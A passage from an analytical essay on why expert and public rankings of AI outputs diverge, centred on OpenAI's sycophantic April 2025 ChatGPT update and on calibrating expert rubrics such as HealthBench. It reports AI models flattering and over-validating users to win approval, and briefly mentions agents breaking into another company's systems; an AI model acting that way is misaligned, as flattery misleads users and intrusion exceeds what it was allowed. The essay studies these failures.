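| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Training favours the frank reply when user approval counts for less than a third of the total, and the flattering reply when it counts for more. User approval can therefore be useful at a low weight, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but harmful at a higher weight.

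### The checks before release

OpenAI checked the update in four ways:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harmful requests from malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Hands-on testing | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and true to the Model Spec | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
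| Trial with users | Thumbs ratings, choices between two replies, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

The trial was an A/B test, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the test compared several candidate versions, one of which was known internally as HH. Users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

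OpenAI has not published how many people took part or how strongly they preferred HH. It describes the number as small, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so one in a thousand would have been 500,000 people. A trial of that size can detect preferences too slight to matter. In 100,000 independent choices between two replies, a version chosen 51% of the time would be about six standard errors above an even split.

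The expert testers were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well. OpenAI informally calls their work "vibe checks" and accepts that it involves judgement and taste. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did the check on HH. The team had about 14 researchers that August, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*. It isn't known how many tested HH or how many objected.

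The testers' exact objection is also unclear. OpenAI says that hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But a member of the team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH had felt off, and the reporters write that the team found it too validating and too eager to keep the conversation going. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. If the employees are right, the testers had found the same fault that users later complained about, whereas OpenAI's account suggests a vaguer unease.

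### Why OpenAI sided with the users

OpenAI describes the decision to release the update as a choice between good test results and "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It went ahead because of positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". It concluded that the testers had noticed a problem that its other measures missed.

Willison took OpenAI's description of vibe checks as more evidence that the whole AI industry runs on "vibes", but in this case the company had overruled the vibe checks. That was understandable, because every formal measure favoured release, and the testers' unquantified unease was hard to weigh against a measured gain in user preference.

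But the formal measures were less reassuring than they looked. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI had also rewarded the model in training for earning thumbs-up ratings, then used thumbs ratings in the user trial to help decide whether the new version was better. A model trained to win approval should do well on such a trial, so it was a poor check on whether the training had gone too far. The same problem arises when translation systems are trained on the metric used to rank them.

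### What the case proves

The episode is weak evidence about how expert testers and users would rank models, though it is often described as a victory of expert judgement over public taste. The testers gave no scores, and neither OpenAI nor the Times reports what the testers thought of the other candidates in the trial. Some testers had reservations about the new version, but we don't know whether they preferred the existing one.

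The existing version had similar faults. Soon after the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included GG, the March version that OpenAI went back to. The company didn't want to go back further because GG was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessors. So the trial may have compared a sycophantic model with a more sycophantic one.

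The two groups also had different tasks. The testers spent a long time with each version and compared its behaviour with the Model Spec, while users reacted to replies in their own conversations. A user who is told that their idea is brilliant can't tell from that reply whether the model would praise any idea. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user missed the flattery, which would be a difference in detection, or noticed and enjoyed it, which would be a difference in weights.

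We can't tell from the later complaints whether most users agreed with the testers, because people who complain online are self-selected and OpenAI hasn't published ratings of HH from after the release. The public was clearly divided, but most users may have gone on liking HH while a vocal minority hated it.

The testers' doubts became famous because the release went badly, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If 10 of every 100 updates were bad, and testers had doubts about 8 of those 10 and 27 of the 90 good ones, they would be right in only 8 of 35 cases, or 23% of the time. Doubts with that record would justify more testing before a release, but blocking every update that testers doubted would stop 27 good updates along with the 8 bad ones. OpenAI would need to record testers' verdicts on every version to find out how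 much weight they deserve.

### Immediate approval and longer-term judgement

In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. This explanation is plausible because users give a thumbs-up based on how a reply feels when they read it, before they act on advice such as quitting a job or confronting a relative. Encouragement that seems harmless in one reply can also do damage when repeated over weeks.

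Measuring satisfaction over a longer period may not solve the problem. Daily return is a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, and HH did better on it too. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that many users objected when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025. They complained that the new model had forgotten their rapport and couldn't follow the private language they had built with the old one. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026, when it still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model, according to Silberling's *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (2026).

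Some of these users had used GPT-4o for months, so their preference reflected more than a hasty reaction to a single reply. They may have valued its warmth and put up with the flattery, or valued both. Either way, a survey of their satisfaction would probably have favoured the more sycophantic model.

Frequent use is also a poor measure of benefit. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the worse outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may use chatbots more. But it does mean that a company can't assume users are better off because they keep coming back. To find out, the company would have to measure what happens to them, such as whether they made decisions they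 later regretted.

### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and the user trial looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, start testing for sycophancy before release, improve its user trials, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early.

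The sycophancy tests soon appeared. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with that model in August, gives these scores on a fixed set of conversations, where lower is better:

| Model | Sycophancy score |
| --- | --- |
| Latest GPT-4o | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast model | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 |

OpenAI also began to measure sycophancy in user trials. In early results, it was 69% less common in the fast GPT-5 model's replies than in GPT-4o's among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. The April trial lacked such a measure, so it could show that users liked a version but not whether flattery was the reason. The improvement may be somewhat overstated, because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If that score was similar to the one used in testing, GPT-5 had in effect been trained to do well on the test.

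An average score can also hide the conversations where sycophancy matters most. According to Anthropic figures that Willison quotes, the company's model Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A test with few conversations on those two subjects would make a model look safer than it is for people who discuss them.

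Tests of longer conversations came later. *Invisible Saboteurs* noted in October 2025 that most evaluations of sycophancy used single questions, which don't reflect how people solve real problems with a chatbot. That month, OpenAI published an addendum to the GPT-5 system card with new tests for emotional reliance and mental health, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI simulated difficult users in extended conversations and checked every reply. Astra did better than its predecessor on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. These tests can catch a model that becomes less safe as a conversation goes on, but not harm that builds up over months of use.

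It is harder to tell whether testers' impressions can now stop a release. The sycophancy section of the GPT-5 card gives only scores and doesn't mention hands-on testers. The Astra card describes evaluations that could block even internal use of the model, but these are formal tests of alignment, introduced after its agents broke into another company's systems. Neither passage gives an example of OpenAI holding back a version because its testers disliked it, even though users liked it. Such a decision might never become public, since companies rarely announce the versions they reject.

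In August 2025, OpenAI moved its Model Behavior team, which had been separate, into the larger post-training group, TechCrunch reported. The move could give the team influence earlier in development, or make it harder for its members to object to their own group's work.

User approval still matters a great deal to OpenAI. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but that it still tracked whether people returned. GPT-5 launched with a router that chooses a model for each question and learns partly from users' preferences. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

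In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Those records could show how often testers and user trials have disagreed since April 2025, and which the company followed when they did.

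## Why expert and public rankings diverge

Most of the other cases, like the ChatGPT update, leave some doubt about why experts and the public disagreed. Votes alone can't determine the reason, and a simple model of how a rater arrives at a score shows why.

### Perception, weights and noise

Suppose that a rater judges each quality of an output, multiplies each judgement by the importance of that quality, and adds up the results:

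score = w_1 × p_1 + w_2 × p_2 + … + noise,

where each p is a quality as the rater perceives it and each w is the weight that the rater gives it. Marco and colleagues' formula for readers looks similar, but software measured their features, so the values were the same for everyone. In this model, two raters can perceive the same output differently.

Take an answer from model A that deserves 8 for correctness and 5 for polish, and one from model B that deserves 6 and 9. Three raters might score them as follows:

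| Rater | Correctness perceived (A, B) | Weights (correctness, polish) | Score for A | Score for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | 8, 6 | 0.7, 0.3 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Reader who values polish | 8, 6 | 0.3, 0.7 | 5.9 | 8.1 |
| Reader who misses errors | 7.5, 6.5 | 0.7, 0.3 | 6.75 | 7.25 |

The expert narrowly prefers A, while both readers prefer B. One reader sees everything the expert sees but puts more weight on polish. The other has the same values as the expert but misses errors.

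Collecting more votes wouldn't reveal whether raters miss differences in correctness or give them less weight. A rater who always perceives half of the true difference in correctness and gives it a weight of 0.7 ranks any list of outputs exactly like someone who perceives the whole difference and gives it a weight of 0.54. Researchers need other evidence, such as which errors each rater noticed.

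The same formula covers other causes of disagreement. More time or stricter instructions can change what raters perceive. A different set of prompts changes the quality of the outputs. Raters who are loyal to a profession add points to anything that looks like its members' work.

### Missed errors

The clearest evidence that raters miss errors comes from translation, where untrained assessors noticed fewer errors than professionals, though professionals missed many too. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), raters reviewed translations already marked for errors, and a main benefit seems to have been that they could find errors missed the first time.

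People can miss errors even when they have the means to check. In a pilot for *Is That Clear?* (2026), 21 online participants each assessed three AI answers about everyday decisions, one of them correct. Six noticed that one answer broke one of the user's requirements, but only one participant noticed that another answer contradicted the source material.

Missed errors change the order of models only when raters miss more of them in some models' answers than in others'. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that when models were made to sound less assertive, crowd workers reported more factual errors than in ordinary answers, while expert annotators found fewer. Crowd workers could therefore rank a confident model above a more accurate but hesitant one.

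Overlooked factual errors can explain only part of the divergence, because many conversations contain few facts to check. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 cases and found only 12 responses that made factual claims. Nine of those contained at least one error, and two users chose the option with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert in Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up.

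### Different values

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates how much different features of an answer affect users' choices. A user with average tastes would choose a perfectly accurate answer over an otherwise similar one scored 7 out of 10 for accuracy only 57% of the time, and would choose an answer one standard deviation longer 60% of the time. These estimates come from choices, which don't show whether users noticed the errors, so the smaller effect of accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that users care less about it than about length.

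The estimates show that people can disagree about whether a feature is good at all. For example, 46% of users dislike emoji, and 42% prefer an answer without a table, even though adding a table slightly raises the average user's preference for an answer. Only 9% prefer shorter answers, however, so most users differ only in how much they like length.

In *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, Higashi (2026) looked for both kinds of difference in ten collections of ratings by about 20,000 people. When people judged faces, they mostly agreed on which features were better but differed in how much each one mattered. They disagreed more deeply about artworks. The main disagreement was roughly over abstract versus figurative art, and 28% of 553 raters had the opposite preference from the group as a whole.

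That split varied between groups of raters. By a stricter measure, 9.6% of the original raters had tastes opposed to the group's overall taste, compared with 3.1% of 129 students in Japan and China who rated some of the same works. The original raters' tastes were also only weakly related to their interest in art. Two samples of the public can therefore differ from each other, and a researcher who saw the same difference between experts and the public might wrongly attribute it to expertise.

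The weights also depend on the question. *Taste versus the Market* (Holbrook and Addis, 2007) studied 219 films released in 2000. Critics' average scores correlated at 0.92 with ordinary viewers' ratings of excellence on IMDb, but at only 0.25 with the films' popularity. This contrast is less dramatic than it looks, because the study measured popularity by how many people had rated a film, which is a poor measure of how much they enjoyed it.

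An earlier music study, also described by Holbrook and Addis, avoided this problem. Trained musicians judged the excellence of 200 performances of "My Funny Valentine". Their scores correlated at about 0.55 with students' ratings of excellence and at 0.37 with other students' ratings of enjoyment. Untrained students therefore agreed more with the experts when they answered the same question. The general readers in the fiction study judged which excerpt was better written, so the gap between them and the experts might have been wider if they had chosen the one they enjoyed more.

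### Professional conventions

Training can teach people to give the same weight to each quality of a work. If it does, experts should agree with one another while disagreeing with the public, as the MFA readers did about prompted AI fiction. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues found the same pattern in poetry in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (2008). College students had ten minutes to write a three-line science-fiction poem, and ten published poets and 106 other students rated the 205 poems for creativity.

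The poets' and students' average ratings correlated at only 0.22. Noise can't explain such a low figure, because the poets' averages had a reliability of 0.83 and the students' 0.94, so two groups with identical tastes would have correlated at about 0.88. The poets also gave much lower scores, but the size of that difference is doubtful because the students' average for one poem was 6.88 on a scale that supposedly ended at 6.

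For short stories, the agreement was much better. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2013), in *Furious Activity vs. Understanding*, compared ten professional writers with what appear to be the same 106 students, and added several groups with intermediate levels of training:

| Raters | Number | Correlation with the professional writers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| College students, random groups | 10 | 0.56 on average |
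| College students, all | 106 | 0.72 |
| Trainee English teachers | 10 | 0.77 |
| Trainee primary teachers | 10 | 0.80 |
| Working English teachers | 9 | 0.86 |
| Students doing research on creativity | 12 | 0.91 |

Raters with more relevant training generally agreed more with the writers, although the trainee English teachers agreed with them slightly less than the trainee primary teachers did. Film ratings show a similar pattern. In research that the 2013 paper summarizes, critics' scores correlated at 0.72 with those of IMDb users, many of whom are keen filmgoers, and at 0.43 with ordinary students' scores.

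Members of a profession don't always share a convention, as the disagreements among the designers in *TASTE* and among Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists showed. In a study of children's musical compositions, also described in the 2013 paper, music teachers and theorists agreed with one another, but three composers disagreed so much that the researcher couldn't use their ratings. Someone who had chosen composers as the most expert raters would have had no common standard to compare with the public's.

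### Machine mannerisms and professional loyalty

Some experts may dislike AI writing because they recognize its habits. The fiction study offers some support for this, but the habits it measured explained only part of the MFA readers' aversion.

Familiarity with AI is different from training in a field. People who use chatbots every day may tire of certain phrases without knowing anything about fiction. A study could test whether this familiarity affects rankings by comparing heavy and light chatbot users among the general public.

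AI judges seem to rate more like the public than like experts. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared 11 language models with human raters on 20 datasets. On tasks with a graded scale, every model's scores correlated better with non-experts' scores than with experts'. The researchers speculate that non-experts and models both rely on surface features, while experts apply stricter criteria from their field. However, the experts and non-experts rated different datasets, so the experts' tasks may have been harder for the models. If the speculation is right, replacing an expert panel with an AI judge would move a ranking towards the public's.

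Experts also have a stake in the result when AI competes with their profession. This may have influenced the MFA readers, who were judging their peers, and the physicians in Shekar and colleagues' study who knew which answers came from AI. Yet the therapists in the counselling study, who didn't know that AI was involved, preferred its replies to those of fellow therapists. Hiding the source may therefore limit the effect of professional loyalty, but it can't remove it entirely if experts recognize their peers' style.

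### Time, procedure and prompts

Professionals often spend longer on each judgement than public raters do, so time may explain part of the difference that many studies attribute entirely to expertise. Extra time may matter because it lets people reread answers. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators who reread were more likely to agree with others about which of two answers was better. But those who repeatedly switched between the answers were more likely to disagree, so extra time can also be a sign that the choice was hard.

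Viewers and juries in the Eurovision Song Contest sometimes choose different winners. In 2015, Italy won the viewers' vote but finished third after the juries' votes were added, according to the fan site wiwibloggs (2025). In *Expert Judgment versus Public Opinion*, Haan, Dijkstra and Dijkstra (2003) looked at the effect of running order on both groups. Organizers draw the order by lot, so a song should not gain from coming later.

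In the national contests that choose Eurovision entries, songs performed later ranked higher with both expert juries and phone voters, but the effect was significantly larger with phone voters. In a phone-voted contest with 11 songs, performing last instead of first improved a song's rank by about two and a half places. Haan and colleagues conclude that experts apply their standards more consistently than the public does, but not that experts' standards are better.

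Even that conclusion depends on who sat on the juries. For the international contest, organizers decided in 1966 that juries should represent the public, and by 1988 they had barred people with an interest in the music industry. If the national juries were similar, many of the "experts" were ordinary listeners. In the later international contests, jurors scored every song, whereas callers only had to pick a favourite. This difference in voting procedure may explain some of the gap that the paper attributes to expertise.

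The choice of prompts can matter even with the same judges, as it did when GPT-4-Turbo compared chatbots on different topics and when listeners rated clips of impossible scenes.

In any of these cases, noise can make the two groups' tastes look further apart than they are. In the short-story study, the correlation between students and writers fell from 0.72 with all 106 students to 0.56 with random groups of ten. The average from ten students had a reliability of 0.53, compared with 0.93 for the full group, and the formula for noisy panels predicts that this difference would lower the correlation to 0.54.

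### The seven cases compared

The table shows how well each cause is supported in each case:

- **Measured:** a study measured the cause fairly directly and found that it affected ratings or agreement.
- **Fits:** the results are consistent with the cause, but also with others.
- **Doubtful:** the evidence suggests that the cause played a small part at most.
- **–:** there is little evidence either way.

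| Cause | Translation | Fiction | Sound | Chatbots | Medicine | Images and design | ChatGPT update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Measured | Fits | Fits | Fits | Measured | – | Fits |
| Weights | Doubtful | Fits | – | Fits | Fits | Measured | Fits |
| Professional convention | Fits | Fits | Fits | – | Doubtful | Doubtful | – |
| AI mannerisms | – | Fits | – | – | – | – | – |
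| Time and procedure | Measured | Fits | – | Fits | Fits | – | Fits |
| Choice of prompts | – | – | Measured | Measured | – | Fits | Fits |
| Experts' self-interest | – | Fits | – | – | Fits | – | – |
| Noise | Fits | Doubtful | Fits | Fits | Measured | Measured | – |

The evidence for differences in detection is strongest in translation and medicine, where raters can check an output against a source text or medical knowledge. Differences in weighting have the best support in design, where there is often nothing to check. Fiction shows one of the clearest differences between experts and the public and has the most plausible causes, but none of them has been measured directly. The same is true of the causes in the ChatGPT update, because OpenAI never published the testers' individual judgements.

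### When the rankings converge

The model also predicts that experts and the public will agree when answer A is better than answer B in every respect and raters perceive this correctly, because any set of positive weights then puts A first. Different weights can change the order only when each answer is better in some respect. Both groups could therefore prefer PrefGen to every rival, or physicians' answers to a chatbot's in the study of questions about medicines, without valuing the same things.

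Larger differences in quality are also easier to notice. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, the average user has a 57% chance of choosing the more accurate answer when the two answers score 10 and 7 for accuracy, and a 73% chance when they score 7 and 3. Users almost never choose an answer that scores 0, though few answers score that low.

We should therefore expect more agreement about weak systems than about strong ones. The English–Russian translation study and the sound-quality ratings both fit this prediction, since the groups agreed on the worst systems but not on the order of the best. As models improve, more of the comparisons developers care about will be between systems with different strengths, so the choice of raters is likely to matter more.

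Rankings should also converge when anyone can see a fault. In the 2013 study by Kaufman and colleagues, engineers and psychology students rated pictures of mousetraps. The two groups' scores correlated at 0.79 on whether a trap would work but only 0.29 on its overall creativity, as we would expect if people need little training to recognize a working mousetrap. But with only five mousetraps, both correlations could easily be due to chance.

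Removing mannerisms can also bring the rankings together, as fine-tuning did for fiction. But the two groups may then agree because fine-tuning has hidden a sign that experts had used to recognize weak writing. Two groups can also agree because both have missed the same error.

### Tests that separate detection from weights

The most direct test is to show public raters the errors that experts found and ask them to choose again. In the example at the start of this section, the reader who misses errors would switch to A after learning that the true correctness scores were 8 and 6, while the reader who values polish would still choose B.

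A study could estimate how much of the gap between public and expert rankings comes from missed errors by showing public raters those errors. Suppose public raters agree with an expert on 60% of pairs, and on 70% once they see the errors. If two experts agree on 75%, then missed errors account for about 10 of the 15 points between the public and the experts. The other five could arise because the two groups weigh criteria differently, although some raters might not have understood why an error mattered.

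Raters who see a list of errors can also infer what the researchers consider important, and might change their votes to please the researchers. To check for this, researchers could show another group an equally long list of harmless differences. They should also run the reverse test, telling experts where ordinary readers got lost, since experts can overlook confusing passages.

In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers to maths and reading questions, and some saw highlights that linked each answer to facts in the question. The highlights saved time but made students more inclined to believe an answer. Students who saw them judged 84% of the correct answers accurately but only 55% of the wrong ones.

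Nobody appears to have run the full test, in which experts and the public rank the same models. In the closest study, *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), participants chose between an AI response with its true and false statements marked and the same response unmarked. They were almost evenly split, even when they had to take responsibility for their choice. This suggests that some people don't want to see the corrections. The study doesn't show whether learning about an error would change which of two models they preferred.

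Wine researchers have tried to separate the two causes in a different way. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) describes experiments in which Roman Weil gave people three glasses, two of which held the same wine. Tasters first tried to identify the odd one out, which tests detection, and then said which wine they preferred. One experiment compared wines from a good and a bad year, and another compared a producer's reserve and regular bottlings. About 40% identified the odd glass, compared with the 33% expected from guessing, and those who succeeded were about equally likely to prefer either wine.

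Goldstein and colleagues take this as evidence that ordinary drinkers don't share experts' preferences even when they can taste the difference. But if only 40% were right, about three quarters of the correct answers were probably guesses. Even if everyone who could taste the difference had preferred the better wine, only about 63% of the successful group would have chosen it, assuming the guessers split evenly. Wine Gourd (2016), a blog about wine data, puts the successful group at 21 to 60 people for each pair of wines, so Weil could easily have missed a real preference. A better test would have each person repeat the task several times, to identify those who can reliably tell the wines apart.

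Asking about perception and preference separately also works for AI outputs. Chi and colleagues asked laypeople how helpful a counselling reply was and which behaviours they noticed in it. With enough ratings of each reply, researchers could compare the helpfulness ratings of people who noticed that it endorsed the user's view with those of people who didn't. If the ratings were equal, failing to notice the endorsement would not explain the reply's popularity.

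### Is the public mistaken?

It seems fair to call a rater's vote a mistake when the rater has overlooked a false statement. Most people who ask a medical question want a true answer, so they would judge the reply differently if they knew about the error. An expert who points out the error is helping the public apply its own standard. But experts have a weaker claim to correct the public when they prefer an unusual sentence to a clear one.

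Blind wine tasting provides an example of such a difference in taste. Goldstein and colleagues collected 6,175 ratings of 523 wines from 506 volunteers who didn't know the prices. About 12% of the volunteers had some wine training. The study's statistical model predicts that if one wine costs ten times as much as another, untrained tasters will rate it about four points lower on a 100-point scale, and trained tasters about seven points higher. The trained tasters' preference for expensive wine was uncertain, but the difference between the groups was statistically significant. Price explained very little of the variation in either group's ratings, so the result doesn't show that their tastes were far apart.

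Price isn't an independent measure of quality, so the result doesn't show that untrained tasters failed to recognize quality. Goldstein and colleagues cite evidence that the critic Robert Parker's ratings raised the prices of Bordeaux wines. If critics influence prices, trained tasters who prefer expensive wine may partly be agreeing with other experts.

Creativity research has a similar problem. The method in Kaufman and colleagues' poetry study treats experts as the final authority on what is creative in their field, so any disagreement counts as the public's error by definition. The average of the 106 students' ratings was highly reliable, which means that the students shared some standard, but it differed from the poets'.

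An outcome that neither group controls would be a better way to judge between expert and public rankings. WU Vienna's *Crowd wisdom* (2024) reports a study of classical music competitions in which audiences predicted performers' later success better than expert juries did. The audiences were also less biased by the musicians' gender and origin. This is good evidence that experts don't always judge more fairly. But later success is an imperfect measure of quality, because a musician's career depends partly on pleasing audiences.

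Experts' taste may also differ from the public's because training changed it, or because training mostly attracts people with unusual tastes. Goldstein and colleagues leave both explanations open for wine. Under the first, some members of the public might come to share the experts' ranking after learning more, while under the second, that ranking may never suit most users. The correlations between writers and English teachers can't show which explanation is right, because people who already liked the same kinds of story as writers may have been more likely to become English teachers. Researchers could test this by having people rank a set of outputs before and after a course, and comparing them with a similar group who didn't take it.

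## Using the disagreement to calibrate expert rubrics

Developers often have a language model score answers against a rubric because having people judge every answer from every new version would be too expensive. An expert panel usually writes the criteria and sets the points. If the public disagrees with the panel about which answers are better, the reasons for the disagreement can show which parts of the rubric to keep and which to change.

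### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) contains 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries took part. Each criterion describes something an answer should include or avoid and is worth between −10 and +10 points. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reproduces part of a rubric for an emergency physician's question about critical care guidelines. One of the rubric's ten criteria requires the correct depth for chest compressions. Another deducts six points for treating the drug vasopressin as a substitute for epinephrine.

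A language model reads the answer and decides which criteria apply. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives the usual scoring formula for rubrics of this kind:

score = (points for all criteria that apply) / (total positive points).

If a rubric has criteria worth 10, 5 and −6 points, an answer that meets both positive criteria but also commits the penalized fault scores (10 + 5 − 6) / 15, or 60%.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed how consistently physicians apply the criteria. The data contained 60,896 judgements by 186 of HealthBench's physicians on whether an answer met one of 34 general criteria. Physicians judging the same answer on the same criterion disagreed 22.5% of the time. Because 77% of judgements were "met", two physicians answering at random in that proportion would disagree about 35% of the time, so kappa, which corrects for chance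 agreement, is only about 0.36. HealthBench's developers reported agreement of 55% to 75%, apparently on a measure that weights "met" and "not met" equally. The language model used for scoring agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

In this exercise, the physicians marked criteria but did not assign points. Two physicians might therefore have agreed on every mark but disagreed about which answer was better, if one cared more about a missing warning and the other about a wrong dose.

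### How much criteria and weights matter

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) distinguishes between rubrics written by experts, those written by language models, and combinations of the two. Three other papers use expert opinion as the standard. In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), three experts voted on each proposed criterion, which stayed only if at least two voted to keep it. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) starts from an existing rubric and adds criteria only where experts' comments reveal a gap. *Rubricon* (2026) adds criteria and then prunes them. In one medical example, pruning removed some criteria that rewarded hedging over clarity.

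The points assigned to each criterion matter because minor criteria can together outweigh an important one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers about the capital of France. One is right, and the other is wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing line. If the heading and the closing line each count as much as correctness, the wrong answer scores higher.

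Yang and colleagues had a language model compare criteria two at a time, decide which mattered more for the question, and turn the results into weights. Across six preference datasets, scoring with these weights identified the preferred answer 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more often than scoring with equal weights. The weights also affected training when they used rubric scores as the reward for three small models. One model's length-corrected win rate on an automated test rose from 16.7% before training to 19.1% with equal weights and 23.5% with the new ones.

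*From Relevance to Utility* (2026) tested a rubric for ranking search results and found that the weights of its criteria hardly mattered. A model agreed with people on 79.3% of 2,000 pairs when it used the full rubric and 68.7% without a rubric. Weighting the criteria equally reduced agreement only to 79.0%, but removing the criteria that penalize faults reduced it to 72.8%. Omitting a criterion can therefore lower agreement more than weighting it badly, so it makes sense to look for missing criteria first.

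Experts and lay people tend to omit different things. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used such services to write criteria for AI answers. They wrote some after reading only the prompt, and more after reading three answers. These are the average numbers of criteria on three topics in the nutrition tasks:

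| Topic | Dietitians, before | Dietitians, after | Lay users, before | Lay users, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety of the diet | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ease of understanding | 0 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Layout | 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The dietitians cared about readability but didn't think of it until they saw answers. The lay users never raised the safety of a diet. With five people in each group, the averages are rough, but the gaps are where we would expect each group to have blind spots.

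### A calibration procedure

A comparison between experts and the public could correct a rubric in six steps:

1. Experts write the rubric before seeing any outputs. Then the experts and a sample of the intended audience choose between the same pairs of answers, with the same question and no model names.
2. Researchers estimate the noise by splitting each group at random and checking how often the two halves prefer different answers. If experts and the public differ no more than the halves do, the comparison gives no reason to change the rubric.
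3. They pull out the pairs on which a clear majority of experts and a clear majority of the public chose differently. New raters from both groups judge these pairs again, because a search for the largest disagreements also turns up accidents.
4. They look for the cause of each disagreement that remains. The public sees the flaws that experts noticed, the experts see where readers got lost, and both groups choose again.
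5. They revise the rubric according to the cause.
6. They test the old and new rubrics on new outputs with new raters, and keep the revision only if it predicts informed choices better.

The fourth step separates differences in detection from differences in weights, and each result calls for a different revision:

| Result | Change to the rubric |
| --- | --- |
| The public changes its choice after seeing the flaw | Keep the criterion |
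| The public values something that the rubric omits, such as readability | Add a criterion for it |
| The public understands the criterion but doesn't care about it | Report it separately, or reduce its weight for that audience |
| Experts can't apply the criterion consistently | Clarify it, and drop it if that fails |
| The disagreement disappears with new raters | Change nothing |

The third rule needs an exception for safety. An answer that leaves out a dangerous drug interaction can harm even a patient who doesn't care about the omission, so the criterion should keep its full weight whatever patients prefer.

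Dropping the most disputed criteria from HealthBench would do little to reduce disagreement, because the choice of criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. It could also do harm, because the criteria on emergency referrals, which a medical rubric can hardly omit, had above-average disagreement, at 25.8%.

Missing information was a more promising target. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed in 28% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, and in about 13% otherwise. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Filling in the patient's age or symptoms might therefore settle some disputes that look like faults in the rubric, but it wouldn't settle most of them, since this factor explained only about 3% of the variation.

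Researchers can also raise agreement in ways that make a criterion worse. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe a study of television violence whose definitions were so rigid that raters agreed well but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll recommend treating disagreement as error when a question has an observable answer, such as a word count, and as information when the answer depends on people's beliefs and experience. A short pilot can show which case applies to a criterion.

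A language model that will apply the revised rubric needs a separate check. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the model with at least three human raters on 50 to 100 examples, to see whether it matches the group as well as one of the group's own members does. That would catch a model that applies the criteria badly, but the model might also ignore a change in them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria and left the answers unchanged, so every verdict should have flipped. Only 16.8% of Gemma's verdicts and 32.2% of LLaMA's did. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty, but these rates are too low to assume that revising a rubric will change the model's scores.

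### A worked example

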